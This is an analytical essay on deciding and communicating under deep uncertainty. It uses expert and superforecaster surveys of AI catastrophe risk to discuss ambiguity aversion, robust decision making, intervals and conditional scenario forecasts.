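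The choices make sense under a rule called maxmin, which judges each bet by the least favourable probabilities that fit the facts. A bet on black has a known one-in-three chance of winning, so it is worth £3.33. A bet on red is worth nothing, because there may be no red balls. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth £6.67, and one on "black or yellow" is worth only £3.33, because there may be no yellow balls.

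A government that followed this rule would treat a risk of "0.1% or 10%" as 10%. It would pay up to £10 million for the protection, compared with £5.05 million if it maximised expected value. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that ambiguity can also be a reason to split donations between projects. Suppose one project works only if a certain theory is right, another works only if it is wrong, and the theory's probability could be anything from 20% to 80%. A donor who gives everything to one project may have only a 20% chance of doing any good, but if she splits the money evenly, half of it is certain to be useful.

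Under a decision rule that is averse to ambiguity, errors in a survey can directly change policy. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, use disagreement between models to measure uncertainty, with data from an expert survey on climate catastrophes. If a badly worded question caused some of the disagreement in a survey, a government averse to ambiguity would pay for protection because of the wording. It would have more reason than an expected-value maximiser to fix the question first.

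The main objection is that ambiguity aversion can make people refuse free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider this irrational, along with a tendency to let money already spent affect later choices. In the urn example, suppose someone plans to bet on "red or yellow", and a friend offers to tell her first whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, both two-colour bets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between black and red, and maxmin leads her to choose black. Listening therefore leaves her with the equivalent of "black or yellow", worth £3.33 to her, instead of "red or yellow", worth £6.67, so she would pay up to £3.33 not to be told.

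In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these implications result from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The woman with the urn is at least consistent in that she knows the news would make her abandon a plan she now prefers. But the result is awkward for people who study existential risk, who recommend research because they know so little.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that the choices people make in Ellsberg's thought experiments come from a habit that serves them well when someone can rig the odds. That would make caution about unknown odds more appropriate for terrorism, where attackers look for weaknesses that defenders haven't assessed, than for asteroids.

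### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from plans instead of probabilities. Analysts simulate how each plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. They often measure performance by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future.

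In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early example from 2000, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a mixture of both. They represented the possible futures with 1,611 combinations of assumptions, such as how fast the economy would grow and how much damage climate change would do. The mixture could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and the new technology became cheaper or better understood as more people adopted it. The analysts could then search for futures in which this advice failed, and revise the plans.

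Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, turn this approach into a rule called robust satisficing. They argue that people should decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the plan that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad see an advantage in asking whether a policy is good enough rather than whether it is best. Suppose a tax is the best policy in 40% of futures, and two nearly identical mixed policies are each best in 30%. Choosing the policy that is best in the most futures would favour the tax, although one or other of the mixed policies is best in 60% of them. If both mixed policies are good enough in all of that 60%, counting the futures in which each policy is good enough avoids this problem.

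Their main worry is that counting futures reintroduces probabilities. Suppose the government deciding whether to buy the £1 million protection considers a plan good enough if its regret is below £500,000. If its analysts list risks of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 10%, going without protection is good enough in three of the four futures. If they list 0.1%, 8%, 9% and 10%, buying protection is good enough in three of the four. Both lists cover the same range, so the answer depends on how many futures the analysts put in each part of it, which amounts to giving those parts different probabilities.

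Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply for cases where analysts count probability estimates instead of possible futures. If no estimate in the set is uniquely correct, a count of how many favour a plan isn't a probability of anything. But they note that people who use these methods often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that one of them is correct. The reply doesn't work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

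This is a serious objection to robust satisficing as a rule for choosing, but it weakens the case for running the simulations much less. Lempert and colleagues have written that their method is meant to show people the main trade-offs, not to determine the best strategy. For example, an analyst who simulates several flood wall designs may find that they all fail in the same kind of storm and propose a new design. She can use that finding whether or not she then maximises expected value.

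### The cost of waiting

A government may be tempted to postpone a decision until researchers have removed the avoidable uncertainty. The National Academies recommend considering more research before a difficult decision if there is time and the cost isn't prohibitive. They add that research can lead to a better decision even when it increases uncertainty by revealing causes that nobody had considered.

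Waiting is itself risky if the danger is already present. Suppose the risk, whether 0.1% or 10%, is spread evenly over ten years, and protection costs the government £100,000 a year. A one-year study would show which figure is correct.

| Plan | Cost if the risk is 0.1% | Cost if the risk is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect for ten years, with no study | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
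| Go without protection until the study ends | £100,000 | £1.9 million | £1 million |
| Protect during the study, then decide | £190,000 | £1 million | £595,000 |

In the second plan, the year without protection cancels out everything the government gains from the study. If the study took two years, this plan would be worse than never doing the study. In the third plan, the government keeps most of the study's benefit, because it is protected during the study and can stop paying if the risk turns out to be low.

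The third plan isn't available if the protection is hard to reverse. A government can cancel a vaccine stockpile more easily than it can reopen an industry it has closed. Waiting for a study can be the best choice when protection is hard to undo and the danger is still some years away. If the uncertainty is irreducible, though, a study wouldn't reduce it, and the government should decide with the average it has.

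The errors that are easiest to remove from existential risk estimates rarely justify much delay. Researchers can reword a question or survey a second panel within months, and in the meantime a government can begin protections that it could later cancel. Researchers may not be able to learn how a future AI system will behave until the system exists. A government that waited until then to act would already be exposed to the danger when it learned how large it was.

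## How to report an estimate with both kinds of uncertainty

A minister who reads that AI has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 can't tell from that figure whether to fund protection, research or a better survey. The best choice depends partly on how much of the uncertainty behind the 5% anyone could remove before she has to act. A writer can convey some of this in several ways, such as adding a range or giving a separate figure for each of several possible futures, but each way omits some information.

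### Numbers, rounded numbers and words

A bare number is easy to remember, but people tend to repeat it without its definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions". In the MIT Delphi study behind the article, a loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, so a reader who stops at the first sentence will probably imagine too many deaths.

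Specialists make the same kind of comparison. In its announcement of AIRO, the panel of language models, the Forecasting Research Institute compares a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, with its own experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The experts were estimating the chance that at least 10% of humanity would die, which is more likely than extinction, so the two opinions differ even more than the percentages do.

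Rounding is meant to stop readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement, but it can also discard real knowledge. Rounding 12% to 10% does little harm, but rounding to whole percentages would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI into zero. In Tetlock's tournaments, rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them measurably less accurate. Readers who see "10%" also can't tell whether the forecaster meant exactly that or anything from 5% to 20%.

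By contrast, AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 looks too precise for a headline, given that the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The decimal place does help people who follow the forecast from week to week.

Words such as "unlikely" avoid false precision but create a larger problem, because people differ considerably in what they take them to mean. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that found this. "Very unlikely" could describe an extinction risk of 3% or one in a million, and much of the debate about existential risk is over which of those is closer to the truth.

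### Intervals that mix different errors

A 95% interval in a drug trial usually describes uncertainty about how well the drug works, which is what readers care about. The interval for the median in a survey about extinction looks the same on the page, but it describes only uncertainty about what a profession believes.

The 2022 tournament's 29 AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI, with a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10%. If the organisers had surveyed 2,900 such experts and their answers had been spread in the same way, the interval would have narrowed to about 2.6% to 3.5%. A quarter of the experts would still have answered 0.25% or less, and another quarter 12% or more, but most readers would take the narrower interval to mean that researchers knew the risk precisely.

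The easiest remedy is to report the spread of answers too. The charts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* show the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, with a warning that these are not confidence intervals. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends a similar approach for the AI Impacts survey. He suggests saying that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, and that the middle half of experts gave between 1% and 60% for 2048. A reader then learns both that the typical expert is unsure and that the experts disagree. Adamczewski admits that this is still a simplification, since nobody answered a question about 2048 directly.

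The minister needs to know how much of the uncertainty is avoidable, and a single wide interval hides this. Some analysts would still prefer one, and it does seem more honest than a narrow interval. The table compares two estimates of 1%, each with some error from the survey and some from ignorance about the future. It gives both errors as standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a factor of ten.

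| | Survey error | Ignorance of the future | Merged 95% interval | Interval after a perfect survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1% to 10% | 0.1% to 9.5% |
| Estimate B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1% to 10% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Estimates A and B have the same merged interval, but a better survey would remove most of the uncertainty about B and very little about A.

Calling the merged interval a "95% interval" also makes all of its width look calculated. A statistician can calculate the survey error of 0.1 from the answers, but the 0.5 for ignorance of the future is a guess, and nobody has a method for producing it when people can't agree on the right model or the list of outcomes. The analyst should give the interval for the survey error and describe the deep uncertainty separately, with a range only if she can explain where its ends came from.

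### A number with its resilience

A forecaster who doesn't want to make her estimate vague can keep the exact number and add how far she expects it to move. She might write "5%, but after another month's work I'd expect to have halved or doubled it". That is much more informative than "roughly 5%", which could mean that she would accept 4% or that she would accept 0.5%.

Her possible future estimates must still average out to her present one. If she thought halving and doubling equally likely, the average would be 6.25%. To hold 5% consistently, she must think halving twice as likely as doubling:

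2/3 × 2.5% + 1/3 × 10% = 5%

She should also say which inquiry she means, because a month of reading may barely change her estimate, while £10 million of experiments might change it tenfold. How much she expects that inquiry to change her estimate indicates how much of her uncertainty is avoidable. She could instead say what a better judge might estimate, as in "5%, but a panel of superforecasters could easily give anything from 0.1% to 15%". This comparison works even if nobody will ever learn the event's right probability.

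An estimate can be resilient for a bad reason. An astronomer's estimate of the risk from an asteroid may be stable because thousands of observations support it. Someone who believes that no research will reveal the aims of future AI systems in time should also expect her 5% estimate to stay the same, and it will look as well supported as the astronomer's. She therefore needs to report, alongside the estimate, what she doesn't know and can't find out.

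Another objection is that a precise figure implies expertise. Readers who see "12%" assume that somebody had grounds for preferring it to 11%, and a journalist short of space will cut the comment about resilience before the number. This is true, but the journalist can cut the word "roughly" just as easily. A reasonable compromise is to keep exact figures in the calculation, so that rounding errors don't compound, and to publish one significant figure. Rounding the result this way never changes an estimate by more than about a third, far less than the eightfold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

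### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports probability separately from the quality of the evidence. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, so "likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Its confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and depend on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged with high confidence that the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C.

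The same report contains a good example of how to treat deep uncertainty. If emissions are very high, the IPCC's likely range for sea level rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. It has low confidence in that larger figure, and reports it separately from the likely range, without a probability.

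The IPCC's scales suit existential risk badly. The lowest likelihood term covers 0 to 1%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and their 0.004% for extinction from natural causes would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is about 95 times the second. Adding terms that each cover a factor of ten would solve this. A harder problem is that very few estimates of extinction would qualify for a likelihood term at all, because the IPCC normally uses these terms only for findings in which it has high or very high confidence.

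Agreement also raises confidence on the IPCC's scale, and shared inputs can produce agreement without any new evidence. A funder can't learn from a confidence term whether more research would help. Confidence is low both for the danger of laboratory accidents, which better records could clarify, and for the aims of AI systems that nobody has designed. Someone reporting on existential risk could still borrow the idea and write "3%, low confidence: almost entirely expert opinion, with wide disagreement". Readers would at least see that the confidence level doesn't follow from the probability.

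### Forecasts for different scenarios

In the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers instead asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, with the overall figures from its announcement of AIRO.

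| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than twelve.

These figures separate uncertainty about the pace of AI from uncertainty about what would follow. Nobody can resolve the uncertainty about pace for a minister who must decide today, but everyone will know much more about it by 2031. If the median expert's other opinions stayed the same, her estimate for 2100 would by then have moved from 5% towards either 2% or 10%. The two conditional figures therefore also give some indication of how resilient the estimate is, and show what evidence would change it.

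For a single consistent forecaster, the overall probability is an average of the conditional ones:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid)

Someone who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and puts the risk within them at 2%, 4% and 10%, gets an overall risk of 4.9%. The panel's medians needn't satisfy this equation, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The summary has no figure for moderate progress, so a reader can't check how close the medians come to satisfying it.

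Each conditional figure still combines several sources of uncertainty. The 10% for rapid progress averages over experts who think disaster is nearly certain and others who think it almost impossible, and it includes their guesses about how governments will respond. In their written reasons, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any event could kill 10% of humanity, and others didn't. The pace of AI progress may not be the largest source of uncertainty. The estimates for the two scenarios differ by a factor of five, but in the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' extinction estimates was 48 times the lower quartile.

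Conditional forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk, either. Imagine that the pace of progress makes no difference at all, and that the risk is 12% if governments are lax and 1% if they are strict. Rapid progress might still be a sign of lax government. If governments are lax in 82% of the futures with rapid progress and in 9% of those with slow progress, then

rapid: 0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 1% = 10%

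slow: 0.09 × 12% + 0.91 × 1% = 2%

These figures match the experts' medians, yet a law that only slowed AI would save nobody. The institute partly accepts this point, since it writes that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists argued that speed itself is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. That supports a causal reading, but it doesn't show how much of the fivefold difference is causal.

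The two sketches also don't cover every case. For example, by 2030 AI might outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work while robots still have trouble climbing stairs, and it isn't obvious which figure would then apply.

Asking about both scenarios shows the fivefold difference between them, which may be more reliable than either the 2% or the 10%. If the answer scale makes all of a respondent's answers ten times too high, the ratio between them stays the same. But people who answer 2% for one scenario and know that the next should be worse may pick another round number. The institute could test for this by giving each scenario to a different half of the panel.

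Readers will be able to check some of Wave 9's conditional forecasts. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. Once the FBI publishes its figure, readers can check the forecast for the scenario that occurred, but not the other.

### How readers respond

Scientists and officials often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the main figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third was told, in place of the range, that there was some uncertainty and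 that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could easily have been due to chance. Combining the first four experiments gave clearer results, shown in the table in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

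| Change compared with giving no uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure more uncertain than other readers did, but didn't trust it or the statisticians any less. The word "estimated" on its own had no detectable effect, and in an earlier experiment people who saw the word without a range didn't seem to notice any uncertainty.

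Ranges and sentences may have had different effects because people inferred different amounts of uncertainty from them. A range has limits, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves the reader to imagine them. Small changes of format may matter too. In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "±99,000" lowered trust in the number by about half a point, but adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000", which contains the same information, had almost no effect. In the next experiment, on migration, the ± format did not clearly lower trust, so the difference between the two formats may not be real. People hostile to immigration trusted the migration figures less in general but reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

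*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) refers to a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty did not undermine credibility.

Applying this to extinction takes some care because the 2020 experiments concerned official statistics about the recent past, with intervals that statisticians know how to calculate. A forecast for 2100 has no comparable basis. Keeping the reader's trust is also the wrong goal if the number deserves little trust.

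In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, but this didn't significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Readers evidently noticed that there was a range but didn't judge its width. Many people might therefore react to "1%, between 0.01% and 10%" much as they would to "1%, between 0.9% and 1.1%". A writer could try to prevent this by explaining the range, for example by adding that the highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, though nobody appears to have tested whether that helps.

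### A model report for Wave 9

The table gives a full report of the experts' estimate for 2100. Items marked "Not in the summary" are missing from the Forecasting Research Institute's public summary of the wave, which links to a separate page with details of the questions.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years |
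| Headline estimate | Median of 5% by 2100: 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Exact question and answer scale | Not in the summary |
| Respondents | AI experts on LEAP, May to June 2026. Number who answered: not in the summary |
| Interval for the median | Not in the summary |
| Spread of the experts' answers | Not in the summary |
| Known wording effects | Not in the summary |
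| Disagreement between groups | Superforecasters' median is 2.4%: not in the summary |
| Shared inputs | Scenario descriptions common to all respondents. Estimates they had already read: not in the summary |
| What research could change | Not in the summary |
| What research could not change in time | Not in the summary |

Most of the blanks would be easy to fill. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) opens by reporting responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and a line like that would fit in a summary. For a panel in its ninth wave, the line should also include the number of dropouts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and the eighth waves.

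The entry on respondents should also describe who they are. In LEAP's first wave, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The organisers counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties. Only 8% of the experts worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. The organisers reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changed the results. But those results concerned matters such as AI's use at work, on which answers may not vary much with experts' backgrounds. Answers about catastrophe could vary far more, so the report should give the median with and without weights.

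The coin-toss method described earlier gives the interval for the median from the ranked answers. If 277 experts answered, as in Wave 2, a 95% interval would run from about the 122nd answer to the 156th. That range covers only an eighth of the panel, so the spread needs its own line. Because people favour round numbers, all 35 answers in the range might be exactly 5%. The interval would then be "5% to 5%", which correctly describes the sampling error but would be absurd as a range for the risk itself.

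For wording, the institute could report that switching from percentages to odds, with examples, lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of several hundred thousand in an earlier survey, and that the effect on this panel is unknown. It could measure that effect by giving a random half of the panel an odds scale.

The superforecasters' 2.4% comes from *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek account of an article by that news agency. It is about half the experts' figure, whereas the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold in 2022. The smaller gap doesn't show that the groups have converged, because the event and the panels are different. In 2022, their estimates were also closer for the death of 10% of humanity than for extinction.

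Shared inputs are the hardest line to complete. LEAP often gives respondents background information and a historical value to start from, which helps people who don't know the subject but can push everyone in the same direction. For a question about the share of American work hours assisted by AI, the organisers supplied 2%, from an early version of a research paper. The later version implied about 4.1%. Adding more respondents could not have corrected the mistake, because they would all have seen the same 2%. The organisers should publish whatever they show to respondents, and ask respondents which well-known estimates of catastrophe they remember.

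For the last two lines, an analyst has to use her own judgement. Tests of answer scales could change the estimate within weeks, and research into how AI systems acquire their aims might change it over several years. The pace of AI progress up to 2030 will become known without research. For someone deciding this year, though, no study could reveal how governments will react to a disaster in the 2060s or identify the dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The analyst should date these entries, because some uncertainty that is irreducible this year will be avoidable by 2031.

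Few newspapers would print the whole table. A version for them might read:

"The typical expert on one panel estimated a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The typical estimate was 2% if AI develops slowly and 10% if it develops fast. People with good forecasting records gave about half the overall figure. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and asking more experts would not make them much more reliable."

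### Whether to publish a number at all

One could argue that all this work is a reason to publish no number, because anyone who quotes the estimate will leave out the caveats, and readers will see a guess that looks like a measurement. On this view, it would be better to describe the danger and the arguments and let people judge for themselves.

In the new preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt these estimates more than most, write that they want the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers, to recognise that no validated method produced them. They aren't trying to make AI safety advocates stop using probabilities.

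A minister who reads only that the risk is "low but serious" still has to decide whether to spend £10 million or £10 billion, so she will supply her own probability, perhaps without noticing. It could differ from the one the writer meant by a factor of a hundred, and nobody would find out. Mistakes are also easier to spot in numbers than in words. The Wave 9 figures show that "fivefold" is wrong for 2030, but no one could have caught the error if the institute had written only that rapid progress is "considerably more dangerous".

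Careful researchers wouldn't keep numbers out of the news by staying silent, either. The article that insider.gr summarises mentions the Anthropic employee who gave more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. It then gives the panel's median estimates for a much milder event by 2030, less than half as far away. The experts' median was 0.3% and the superforecasters' was 0.1%. The comparison isn't exact, but without the panel's figures, readers would have had only the employee's.

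The case against publishing is much stronger when respondents have no settled opinion, as with the people who answered 5% on one scale and one in 15 million on another. Either figure alone would mislead, however many caveats it had, so the organisers should publish both side by side or report only comparisons between threats.
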